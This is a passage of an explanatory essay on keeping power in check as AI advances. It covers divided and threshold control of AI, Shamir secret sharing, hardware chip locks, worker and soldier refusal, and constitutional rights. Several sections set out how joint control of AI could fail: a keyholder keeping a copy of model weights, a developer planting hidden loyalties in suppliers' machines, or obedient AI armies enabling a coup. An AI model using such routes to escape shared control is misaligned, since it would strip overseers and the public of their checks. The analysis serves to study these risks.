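O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident in their proposal for AI agents that exercise government power, and are unsure when other AI agents should have to refuse unlawful orders. A requirement that covered only the state's agents would leave citizens free to use AI against an unjust law, but it would also let criminals and powerful companies buy AI agents that break the law for them.

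## The argument for dividing control of AI among rivals

A ruler who can retrain AI agents, or buy them from another developer, can get rid of any that refuse unlawful orders. Supporters of divided control therefore care most about who controls the AI. They think rules last only where rivals can punish a breach, so they want several rivals to have AI strong enough to punish one. In Weingast's game, the lawful outcome disappeared once two groups acting together could no longer remove the ruler. Spreading strong AI among the groups could restore that outcome if they were willing to use it against the ruler.

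### Means and motives

Madison had argued that written limits would not hold, and he set out his remedy in *The Federalist 51* (1788). He wanted to arrange the government so that its own parts kept one another in place. Each branch needed "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for pay, as Virginia's judges had. Officials also needed both legal means of resisting the other branches and a personal reason to use them. A senator who loses importance whenever the Senate does will defend it out of self-interest. Madison wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition" and that the means of defence had to match the danger of attack.

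Madison thought the legislature would always be the strongest branch in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two houses and strengthen the president. He doubted that an absolute presidential veto would be enough, because a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested that the president and the weaker house could support each other against the stronger house.

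Madison also considered protecting minorities through a power independent of society, such as a hereditary king. He thought this safeguard unreliable, since the king might side with an unjust majority or turn on everyone. An AI army that defended democracy on its own judgment, as Alexander suggests, would face the same objection.

Madison's tests also show how a division of power can exist only on paper. Suppose a country's army, courts and parliament each have their own AI systems, but one company supplies all of them and can update them whenever it likes. The company could then direct all three institutions.

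### Which capabilities to share

Ball points out that America's founders borrowed metaphors such as "orbits" and "spheres" from Newton's physics. His own model of a balance is the solar system, where moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun, rather than a scattering of rocks. He wants people to have broad access to AI, even if this somewhat reduces security and growth, and would limit collective action to a small category of serious risks. He also wants people to be able to trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation, without ending anonymous use. He admits that these principles conflict, and does not explain how to tell when power has become too concentrated. He works for OpenAI, one of the companies such a balance would have to restrain.

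Forethought is more specific. It would share each capability according to the harm it could do.

| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategy, including political planning | The public if possible, and otherwise staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, and outside auditors |
| Hacking | At first only the people securing critical systems, while several parties monitor them |
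| Military | Few people, under the oversight of several government bodies |

For AI armies, Forethought suggests two ways to stop one person from commanding enough machines for a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general would still need the officers' cooperation. Or large groups of machines could act only when several senior people approved, and a court could veto unlawful orders. Forethought also suggests that the army buy from several suppliers, and that those suppliers build on AI from different developers. Otherwise one developer could secretly corrupt every supplier's machines.

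Access to a model is much less useful without the computing power to run it. If a parliament could run one copy of an AI strategist while the president ran a million, the president would have far more capability even though both had access to the same model.

### The arithmetic of joint control

Suppose that *n* people hold keys to a system and an action requires approval from any *k* of them. Any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block the action, because only *k* − 1 are then left to approve it. Each extra approval that a rule requires therefore reduces the number of people needed to block an action by one.

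| Rule | Can act | Can block | Absences it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Cryptography can enforce such a rule. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method needs only one number per person. To require two people, it sets the secret as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two people can combine their points to find the line and the secret, but one point alone is consistent with every possible height. To require more people, the method uses a curve that takes more points to determine.

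Shamir noted that a company whose cheques needed every executive's signature would be safe but inconvenient. If any three signatures were enough, a dishonest executive would need two accomplices. He also warned that giving everyone a veto could paralyse a group.

The right number of keys to require depends on whether a wrongful action or a wrongful block would do more harm. Suppose each of nine keyholders independently has a 30 per cent chance of being corrupt. Under the 5 of 9 rule, there is about a 10 per cent chance that enough keyholders are corrupt to act alone or to block everyone else. Under the 7 of 9 rule, the chance that corrupt keyholders could act alone falls to 0.4 per cent, but the chance that they could block the rest rises to 54 per cent. A country might therefore require seven keys to send an AI army into its capital. It would not want the same rule for switching the army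 off, because three corrupt keyholders could then keep it running. It could let any three keyholders order a shutdown, but three corrupt ones could then disarm the country.

A party can stop a machine by refusing approval only if the machine's permission to run expires. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider this problem for AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces agreed rules. In their basic design, every major state or bloc must sign a change to the rules, and the chips lock unless they receive an update every few months. If each update needed every signature, one state could shut down the whole industry by refusing to sign, so Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. But if that group is too small, its members could agree to stricter rules in public and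 secretly extend the old ones for their own chips.

The arithmetic also holds only if the keyholders are independent. A president who could appoint and dismiss five of the nine would in effect hold five keys, which is why Madison cared so much about who chose the members of each branch.

### When one party can copy the system

Shamir's method protects a secret only until someone combines the pieces. In his example, a company's cheque-signing machine rebuilds the secret key each time and then destroys it. An executive who managed to save a copy would never need the other executives' approval again.

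An AI model is a file, so a keyholder could copy it. Suppose seven of nine keyholders approve the use of a military model, and one of them secretly keeps a copy. If she has enough computers to run it, the approval rule no longer constrains her, although it still binds the other eight. A keyholder who can train an equally good model can also escape the rule, without stealing anything.

Joint control of AI therefore depends on controlling something that is harder to copy, such as advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie consider a state that finds a way round the rules on its own chips and then refuses to sign any change that would fix the flaw. That state could become the only one the rules did not bind. They suggest that two blocs could each design a processor for every chip, and that the chip would lock if the processors disagreed. States could also spread chip production so that no bloc could make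 the best chips alone. They noted that in 2025 no state had the whole supply chain within its borders.

If every party had its own copy, joint control would end because each could act without permission. Fear of how the others might respond could still deter each party. This arrangement would not need a perfect lock, but it would protect less against a surprise attack because the others could respond only after the attack began.

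### Keyholders who agree with each other

Dividing control of AI among several people is no safeguard if they want the same thing. In Alexander's example, the president, speaker and military chiefs agree to rule together.

Madison thought variety guarded against collusion. In a large republic with many interests and religious sects, he argued, a majority could seldom unite except on grounds of justice and the general good. In a state as small as Rhode Island, he expected one faction to oppress the rest repeatedly. But he was writing about thousands or millions of voters, and a handful of officials who meet every week more closely resemble the small state. His reasoning supports choosing more keyholders with conflicting interests, such as opposition leaders, judges and outside auditors. A plot would then need more people, any of whom might report it. Forethought also proposes that AI systems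 alert independent parties when anyone asks for help with a coup.

The approval rule also affects how far plotters can trust one another. If all three keyholders must approve, a plot is hard to start, but each plotter can veto any attempt by the others to turn the army on him. If any two can approve, two are enough to seize power, but each might hesitate because the other could later drop him and join with the third. Requiring unanimity therefore makes a plot harder to form, but also harder to break up once it has formed.

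Rivals can also harm the public without conspiring. Five competing AI companies might prevent each other from taking over the state and still all oppose a tax on AI profits. Dividing power protects people much better from domination by one holder than from interests that all the holders share.

### A lead that grows

A balance also requires rivals to stay roughly equal, which rising costs may prevent by leaving only a few companies at the frontier. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, adds that those companies might keep all the economic value their systems create.

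Forethought thinks that once AI can do AI research, a developer that delays sharing a model by a few months could leave everyone else far behind. Suppose one developer is three months ahead. If capability doubles every year, its model is about 19 per cent more capable than its rival's. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its model eight times as capable. The leader could also use its advantage to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage their work.

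A government could hold on to a lead in a similar way. Leicht's essay *Locked Down* argues that states could use advanced AI to watch rival developers and monitor chips, whereas they could not use printing presses to stop other people from printing. He thinks a state that gained control of AI might therefore keep it.

Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways for states to keep their AI capabilities roughly equal. They could cap the computing power each uses for training, but better algorithms would still let some of them pull ahead. They could require leaders to share their best models. Each bloc could also have the power to switch off many of the others' AI chips, so that a state that fell behind could bargain for a slowdown or access.

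The leader has to give something up in each case, so timing matters. Madison thought uncertainty about their own future leads the strong to accept a government that protects the weak. A developer or state has the same reason to accept limits only while it might still lose the race. Aarne and Petrie likewise expect states falling behind to press for a balance early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

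### Rivals who cannot slow down

Competition may also push everyone to build dangerous systems faster. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Can Say No?* that a company that paused alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer, and that the same is true of countries. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and he thought the stronger forms of global agreement were unlikely.

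Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an industry in which companies build AI and outside evaluators can examine it and give warnings, but no outsider has the authority to stop it. Control there is already divided, but the evaluators lack what Madison called the means to resist. This is a serious objection to rivalry without any shared control.

A single central project would remove much of the racing. Forethought grants that such a project could also invest more in safety and better protect its models from theft. But nobody outside the project would know enough to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and the army and government would depend on one supplier. Forethought would avoid such a project unless other risks made it necessary.

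Rivals can sometimes agree to check each other without merging. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to admit each other's inspectors to their missile sites. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for much less at first, which is that each AI company publish the name of the person who can stop a system and show that someone has used or tested that power. One company can do this alone because it does not require anyone to slow down. However, it would not restrain a rival that ignored the example.

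### Sharing with the malicious

Wide access helps malicious users as well as citizens. If one person in a million would use an AI system to cause mass harm, ten million users would include about ten such people. Two hundred vetted officials would almost certainly include none, but a few of them might be able to use their exclusive access to take over the state. Forethought calls the first danger proliferation risk and the second coup risk, and thinks sharing a dangerous capability with several trusted parties can keep both low.

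When people hold a capability separately, any one of them can misuse it, so the danger grows with every new holder. Joint control reduces this danger because at least *k* holders must cooperate to misuse the capability. It therefore suits capabilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands, such as designing weapons. Skill in political strategy is mainly dangerous when one side has far more of it than the others, so sharing it widely is safer.

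Leicht doubts that governments will accept much sharing. Anyone can download an open model and train away its safeguards, and he expects officials to respond to each new danger by taking more control. He says the US government took Anthropic's Fable 5 model off the market by imposing export controls on it. He would not fight this trend directly, because he thinks the security case is too strong. He would instead divide the new powers between civilian and intelligence agencies, between Congress and the president, and between government and independent evaluators. If the evaluators become better at testing models than the intelligence agencies, he argues, it will be harder to justify doing that work in secret.

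Shared keys may also restrict access to a capability only for a while. Leicht expects that open models on ordinary computers will eventually pose the dangers that now come only from the most advanced systems, and nobody can require nine signatures for software that runs on a laptop. Forethought wants defenders to get new hacking capabilities first so that they can repair critical systems before attackers catch up. Defenders would have to finish those repairs while their lead lasts, but a long lead also threatens the balance among rivals.

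## How far rulers still depend on people's cooperation

Dividing control of AI among rivals would matter less if rulers still needed thousands of soldiers, officials and workers, because those people can already refuse to help break the law. In the past, such refusals sometimes brought governments down. Whether rulers still need these people depends partly on how much of their work machines now do.

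### When soldiers stop obeying

In their 2008 journal article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and visibly contributed to the result. By that measure, 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

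Stephan and Chenoweth also recorded whether security forces had defected, meaning they had stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Where a regime used violence against a campaign, defections more than quadrupled the campaign's estimated chances of success. But soldiers may abandon a ruler because they see he is losing, and the dataset describes each campaign only in its peak year, so it doesn't show whether the defections came before or after the campaign started winning.

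Security forces defected in only 52 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civil servants or other civilians may have withdrawn their support in some of the others, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. If so, a ruler who replaced every soldier but kept his clerks and engineers would still be vulnerable if they stopped cooperating.

Security forces often refuse orders quietly, by shirking. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2026) found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support from it, while desertion and changing sides were more likely during violent campaigns. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) also treats shirking as a form of defection, and concludes that defection substantially raises a nonviolent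 campaign's chances of success. A police driver who takes a wrong turning on the way to a demonstration is hard to punish. An obedient machine does not shirk in this way, and an officer who wants to stop it has to switch it off or break it. Automation can therefore take away the safest way of refusing, even from people who keep their jobs.

Rulers have long tried to protect themselves from their own forces, for example by setting up rival units to watch one another, but those units also consisted of people who could change their minds. In *Military Defection*, Dahl (2016) found that defection was more likely in regimes that had used many such measures, which may explain why some governments that look very stable collapse quickly.

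Other scholars dispute the comparison between nonviolent and violent campaigns. Dworschak (2023) argues in *Civil resistance in the streetlight* that failed nonviolent campaigns often go unrecorded because a crushed protest attracts less attention than a war. In his simulations, adding a single such failure overturned, on average, the main statistical finding of Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) add in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured its argument, though they do not claim that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026.

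This dispute casts less doubt on the link between defection and success. If most of the unrecorded campaigns failed while the security forces kept obeying, adding them to the data would lower the measured success rate and make defection look more important.

Resistance campaigns have become less likely to succeed. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Nonviolent campaigns had succeeded as much as 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s, but since 2010 fewer than 34 per cent of them had succeeded, along with only 8 per cent of violent campaigns. According to Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, mass movements that demand democracy have been defeated in about 90 per cent of cases since 2010.

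Governments may have learned to repress more cleverly, for instance by infiltrating movements and provoking them to violence. Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements. Peak participation in the average nonviolent campaign fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Organisers relied more on demonstrations, which they could arrange online at short notice, and less on general strikes. On this account, rulers still depended on people's cooperation, but their opponents got worse at withdrawing it. But organising online also made activists easier to monitor, a task software does well.

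### Moscow, August 1991

The men who tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991 had formal control of nearly all the state's armed forces and police. They included the vice-president, the prime minister, the ministers of defence and the interior, and the head of the KGB, the security service. On 18 August they confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea, two days before he was due to sign a treaty giving the republics more power. The next morning they announced that he was ill and that the vice-president had taken over under the constitution. Then they sent tanks into Moscow.

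KGB special forces were near the country house of Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, but they did not stop him from driving to the Russian parliament building. He climbed onto a tank there, called the takeover unconstitutional and appealed for a general strike. Journalists at state television got footage of him onto the evening news, so millions of people learned that someone was resisting and that others knew it too. The groups in Weingast's coordination game need this common knowledge before they can act together. Several tank crews outside the parliament went over to Yeltsin, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the building.

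An assault on the building would have needed the KGB's Alpha unit, paratroopers and interior ministry troops. Alpha's officers said afterwards that they had refused to take part. Commanders of the paratroopers and the interior troops stalled, and the head of the air force urged the defence minister to withdraw. Three young men died in a clash with an armoured column on the night of 20 August, but no assault followed. The defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow the next day, and the coup collapsed.

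The officers who described their defiance had good reason to exaggerate it once the plotters had lost. Historians still disagree about whether anyone gave a final order to attack, and the plotters may have lost their nerve. Even so, their colleagues kept raising objections while they hesitated. With obedient machines in place of Alpha and the paratroopers, the defence minister could have ordered the attack without consulting any colonels, though he would still have had to be willing to kill a large crowd in his own capital.

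### Rulers who do not need taxpayers

In 2011, as the Arab uprisings began to topple other rulers, the government of Bahrain crushed a nonviolent movement against its monarchy. Many of its police were foreign recruits, Saudi Arabia sent troops to help, and most of the government's revenue came from oil. States like this offer a partial test of how rulers behave when they do not need their citizens' taxes.

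In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. He tested several explanations. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and hand out favours, which dampens demands for democracy, and they can pay for stronger security forces. Oil wealth may also fail to produce the industrial and service jobs that usually make people more likely to demand a say in government.

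Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later used data going back to 1800 and concluded that there was no such curse. Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined the same data and models in *The big oil change*. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found a pronounced effect from about 1980. *The big oil change* attributes the difference to who received the money, because governments in developing countries did not capture the profits from their own oil until the 1970s. By the same reasoning, a government whose country buys its AI from foreign firms would gain much less independence from its taxpayers than one that collected the profits of AI firms.

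Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. He had taken a side in that debate, and there are exceptions. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico democratised at the end of the twentieth century despite being major producers.

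Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the idea of the oil curse to AI. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring them taxes, profits or political support, and that once AI earns the money, powerful actors lose their reason to pay for schools, wages and welfare. They expect this to be worse than the oil curse, because oil runs out and rulers with oil still need people to staff the army and the bureaucracy. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

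Drago and Laine's own examples suggest that rulers with resource income do not always neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Researchers they cite attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which gives some rulers a reason to spend money on the public. Drago and Laine doubt that a ruler with advanced AI would feel this threat, because surveillance would reveal plots early and cheap drones could defeat an uprising.

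They take more hope from Norway, which was a stable democracy with working courts and an honest civil service before it found oil. Its institutions could control the new money because the people receiving it did not have to build them. If the comparison holds, legal safeguards that are already strong when AI wealth arrives will control it much better. AI profits may also be less secure than oil profits, because rival developers constantly undercut each other by building better systems, while nobody can undercut a government's ownership of an oilfield that way.

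Rulers need more than taxes from their people, as Iran's revolution showed. The Shah's large oil income let him do without taxpayers, but he still depended on the workers who pumped the oil and on the soldiers in his army, one of the strongest in the region. Oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978, and by the end of the year production had fallen from nearly six million barrels a day to less than Iran consumed. In February 1979 the generals declared the army neutral, and the government the Shah had left behind fell the same day.

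### Weapons and their crews

In the war in Ukraine, some drones carry software that locks onto a target chosen by the pilot and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, so jamming the radio link no longer stops them. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv with only flying drones and ground robots. Soldiers still chose the targets, drove the robots and repaired them, but none had to cross the battlefield.

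Unmanned weapons can need many people. Around 2011, the US Air Force used about 170 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air round the clock, including pilots, camera operators, intelligence analysts and mechanics. A small attack drone of the kind used in Ukraine needs a crew of a few people. Each strike therefore now requires fewer people to cooperate, but an army that launches thousands of drones a day still needs thousands of crew members, any of whom could refuse.

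Soldiers can refuse an order as unlawful only if they recognise that it is. Israeli officers told reporters in 2024 that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed this account and said analysts checked every target independently. If the officers were right, the people approving strikes could still formally refuse, but they had little time or information to judge when they should.

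Engineers can also refuse to cooperate. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on software that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons. Engineers' refusal delays a government that has other suppliers, and stops it only if nobody else can do the work.

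### Police and clerks

Police now use machines for much of their searching, but people still make most of the arrests. In Xinjiang, in western China, a police computer system combined camera footage, phone data and personal records to pick out people for investigation. According to a leaked official bulletin, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and jailed another 706. Officers had to find and detain each of these people and could have refused, so the system depended on their willingness to obey.

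Surveillance of this kind changes the refusal model described earlier, even though officers still make the arrests. If software finds a suspect in minutes, the ruler needs fewer officers to make the same number of arrests.

Office work is easier to automate completely. Australian government staff used to check suspected welfare overpayments, handling about 20,000 cases a year. From 2016 an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, sent up to 20,000 notices a week. It unlawfully estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their yearly earnings. Some staff objected, but the notices still went out because no official had to approve each one.

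Lawyers and claimants eventually stopped Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme. In 2019 the government conceded in court that one woman's debt had no legal basis, and it later agreed to repay or cancel about 1.7 billion Australian dollars of debts affecting more than 400,000 people. The legal challenges worked because ministers accepted that they had to obey the courts. If a government ignored the courts, the people best placed to stop such a scheme would be the few engineers and contractors who ran its databases.

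### Chips, power and repairs

A ruler who relied on machines would also need the people who make and maintain them, and those people would have the kind of leverage the Shah's oil workers had. Making advanced chips takes many such workers. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC alone employs more than 80,000. It depends on a Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits, and on ASML's engineers to keep them running.

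Even so, a strike in a chip factory may do little at first. In July 2024 about 6,500 Samsung workers in South Korea walked out, by their union's count, and the company said production carried on as normal. Modern chip factories are highly automated, and managers can cover for some of the absent staff. Chips also work for years once installed, so a longer strike would keep a ruler from expanding his robot police, but the robots he already had would go on working.

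Power workers can apply pressure faster, since a data centre cut off from the grid stops when its batteries and generators run out. American law requires licensed operators in the control rooms of nuclear power stations, and grid operators have to balance supply and demand at every moment. A ruler could prepare for these workers' refusal by building solar farms and batteries, which need few staff, or by storing fuel.

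To succeed, workers who refuse to cooperate have to hold out longer than the ruler can manage without them, so a ruler's preparations matter. When Britain's coal miners struck in early 1974, the government was already rationing electricity to industry, and the prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election and lost it. When the miners struck again in 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government had built up large stocks of coal. Some miners also kept working, and the strike failed after a year.

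Armies still need people to build and repair their robots, including technicians to replace batteries, motors and sensors. But these technicians could be few, well paid and carefully chosen, and a ruler could recruit them abroad, as Bahrain did for its police. The technicians might also not know how their employer used the robots.

Some of the people whose refusal would matter most live in other countries. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and Chinese officials cannot overrule that decision. The Dutch government acted under American pressure and for security reasons. A government that wanted to imprison its opponents unlawfully would have to worry about Dutch engineers only if the engineers or the Dutch government cared enough about those prisoners to stop work.

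## Whether written rights change what governments do

Nearly every national constitution now lists rights that the government must respect. Lawyers call these written rights de jure and the protection people actually get de facto. In some countries the two are almost unrelated. As ConstitutionNet's *Constitutions…in Dictatorships?* (2014) points out, North Korea's constitution guarantees free speech, assembly and association. The Soviet constitution also guaranteed freedom of speech, but citizens could be punished for what they said.

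Few governments are as repressive as North Korea's, and it is harder to tell whether written rights lead an ordinary government to treat people better.

### Measuring the gap

"Sham Constitutions" (2013), by the law professors David Law and Mila Versteeg, tries to measure how far governments fall short of the rights their constitutions promise. It covers personal integrity rights such as freedom from torture, civil and political freedoms, and socioeconomic and group rights. Law described the scoring in a 2012 post on the blog I-CONnect, *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"*. Countries that promise many rights and then fail to uphold them score worst. Sudan came last, just below Zimbabwe. Uganda was not among the worst 25, although a Ugandan law lecturer had recently called its constitution "an elaborate farce".

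The score measures broken promises, not how badly a government behaves overall. Suppose one government promises ten rights and honours six, while another promises only two of them and violates all ten. The first has broken four promises and the second two, so the first scores worse even though its people are better off. Saudi Arabia's Basic Law of 1992, for example, contains no right to free speech and requires the media to use polite language, so censorship there breaks no constitutional promise.

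Law and Versteeg later compared types of government between 1981 and 2008 and found that civilian dictatorships, including one-party states, were more likely than monarchies or military regimes to have sham constitutions. Differences in wealth, region and civil war did not explain this. A likely reason is that a king can justify his rule by birth or religion, whereas a ruling party that claims to govern for the people has to make promises that support the claim.

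Some gaps between written rights and practice have more to do with poverty than with deceit. ConstitutionNet notes that Niger's constitution guarantees health and education, although the country ranked last of 182 on the Human Development Index, which compares countries' income, health and education. Even a government that wanted to keep that promise might have been unable to.

Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2023), in *The comparative constitutional compliance database*, compared constitutional rules with practice in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. Compliance rose over that period, mostly around 1990, when communist governments were collapsing across Europe.

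Versteeg told the University of Virginia, where she teaches, that only 12.3 per cent of the countries whose constitutions ban torture fully uphold the ban. Full compliance is a strict standard, since a few cases in police cells are enough to fail it. The figure is also weak evidence of whether the bans work, since a country that has just escaped a dictatorship may ban torture because its police are used to practising it.

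### Rights with an organisation behind them

To find out whether written rights make a difference, researchers have to compare countries that have a right in their constitution with similar countries that do not. Versteeg and Adam Chilton, a law professor at the University of Chicago, did this for six political rights across 186 countries in a 2016 article. Countries whose constitutions included rights that depend on organisations, such as the rights to form unions and political parties, protected those rights better in practice. Including rights that a person can exercise alone, such as free speech, made no such difference.

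Their 2020 book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, added surveys in Turkey and the United States and case studies of Tunisia, Myanmar, Russia and Poland. They also counted religious freedom as an organisational right, because most believers worship in groups that have leaders, money and buildings. In their introduction to *Measuring Impact in Constitutional Law*, a University of Chicago Law Review symposium on the book, they wrote that rights protecting organisations "can be powerful tools to push back against repression".

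If the police arrest a journalist for an article, her readers may be angry, but each of them would take a risk by protesting and most will never meet. If the government bans a union, its leaders lose their jobs and its members lose their bargaining power, so they have strong reasons to resist, and they already have a membership list, a strike fund and lawyers. In Weingast's game, citizens fail to resist because nobody knows whether others will join in, and a union has already solved much of that problem.

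A strong organisation may also be the reason the right is in the constitution. Tunisia's main union federation was founded in 1946, ten years before the country became independent, and in 2013 it helped broker the compromise that led to a new constitution. If strong unions demand union rights and also defend them, the statistics would look much the same even if the written rights had no effect. A cleaner test would compare similar places that differed only in their written rights. In the symposium, Adi Leibovitch and Alexander Stremitzer mention a right to legal representation that some Chinese provinces had introduced and others had not.

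Property rights are an awkward case for the theory. *The Politics of Takings Clauses* (Versteeg 2015) found no observable relationship between constitutional limits on seizing property and the actual risk of expropriation, even though many owners are rich and can hire good lawyers to defend those limits. Perhaps owners do not act together as union members do, or perhaps the rich protect themselves through private deals with ministers whatever the constitution says.

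Even organised groups can fail to defend their rights. Myanmar's National League for Democracy won more than 80 per cent of the contested seats in the 2020 election. The army seized power the following February, and its election commission dissolved the party in 2023. In 2017 Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses despite the constitution's guarantee of religious freedom. Chilton and Versteeg compare organisational rights to speed bumps, which slow a determined government without stopping it. The delay can matter a great deal if an election or a foreign ally's decision comes during it.

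### When more rights give less protection

Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argue in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* that adding rights nobody will defend does damage, even if unions and churches defend their own rights.

Most people seem to think that adding constitutional rights does not weaken existing ones. In August 2022, less than three weeks before Chileans voted on a draft constitution with one of the longest lists of rights in the world, Chilton and Versteeg surveyed 4,046 of them. Among those asked directly whether more constitutional rights are better, 76.8 per cent said yes. In an experiment, respondents imagined a country that already had a constitutional right to healthcare or to gender equality and was about to add 5, 10, 15 or 20 new rights. They rated the effect on the existing right from 1, the largest deterioration, to 5, the largest improvement. The average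 was 3.14 for healthcare and 3.60 for gender equality, and the number of new rights made little difference. Most respondents still planned to reject the draft, as most voters then did.

Chilton and Versteeg think long lists of constitutional rights do some harm, because such rights are supposed to be priorities. No government can treat a hundred things as priorities, so officials choose among them. The ban on torture may then start to look like one more aspiration, alongside the right to enjoy the city. A longer list also creates more conflicts between rights. A government that violates one right can say it is protecting another, which makes it harder for citizens to agree that it has broken the constitution.

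To test this, they used data on 102 possible rights in up to 198 countries from 1946 to 2018. The number of these rights in the median constitution rose from 24 to 44 over the period. They measured practice with the Human Rights Score, which combines several datasets and has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Adjusted for wealth, population and democracy, the average score was 0.39 for a country at the 10th percentile for number of rights and −0.14 for one at the 90th.

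Chilton and Versteeg also compared 96 adoptions of a new constitution, following each country's record from five years before adoption to ten years after. Of the new constitutions, 23 had 55 or more rights. Scores in those 23 cases worsened after adoption by about 0.3 of a standard deviation relative to the other 73, although the two groups had followed similar paths beforehand. The estimate stayed negative whatever cutoff they used to separate many rights from few, but it was statistically significant only for cutoffs above roughly the 65th percentile.

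They admit that this does not prove that long lists cause worse treatment, because rights were not assigned to countries at random. A deeply divided country might write a long list to satisfy every faction and then become repressive because of those divisions. The Human Rights Score also rests mainly on records of torture, political killings, disappearances and political imprisonment, so it would not capture repression by a government that closed every independent newspaper but jailed nobody.

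Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, in *Can new constitutions tighten the reins?*, reached a more hopeful result with data on 175 countries since 1900. Governments complied better after adopting a new constitution, even though new constitutions tend to contain more constraints. Amendments had no significant effect. This is compatible with the less hopeful result, since new constitutions could improve compliance on average while the longest ones improve it least. But countries often write a new constitution when a dictatorship falls, and the change of government may improve compliance more than the text does.

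Russia, whose 1993 constitution has one of the longer lists of rights, provides the best evidence that officials can use one right to restrict another. In 2012 a Moscow court sent members of the punk group Pussy Riot to penal colonies for performing a protest song in a cathedral, reasoning that they had violated believers' constitutional right to worship. In 2017 parliament decriminalised a first offence of beating a family member if the victim did not need hospital treatment. The law's main author said that state intrusion into the family would be unconstitutional. The next year parliament ended the compulsory teaching of minority languages, citing pupils' freedom to choose.

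These cases all come long after 1993, so they do not explain why Russia's average score fell from about −1.2 in the five years before the constitution to −1.8 in the ten years after. Russia fought two wars in Chechnya in that decade, which probably explains much of the fall. The constitution also allows laws to restrict rights for the sake of morality, health or state security. Parliament copies this wording into its restrictions, and courts often accept them because the wording matches. A short bill of rights with the same exception would be just as easy to get round.

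### Why dictators write rights down

Many dictators promise a great deal in writing, though they could avoid accusations of hypocrisy by promising nothing, as Saudi Arabia's kings largely have. They do so because the text is useful to them. It can provide cover for repression, as in Russia, and it can help a ruler stay in office. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reports that since 2013 constitutional reforms made as part of a real move to democracy have almost disappeared. Leaders have instead rewritten constitutions to entrench themselves.

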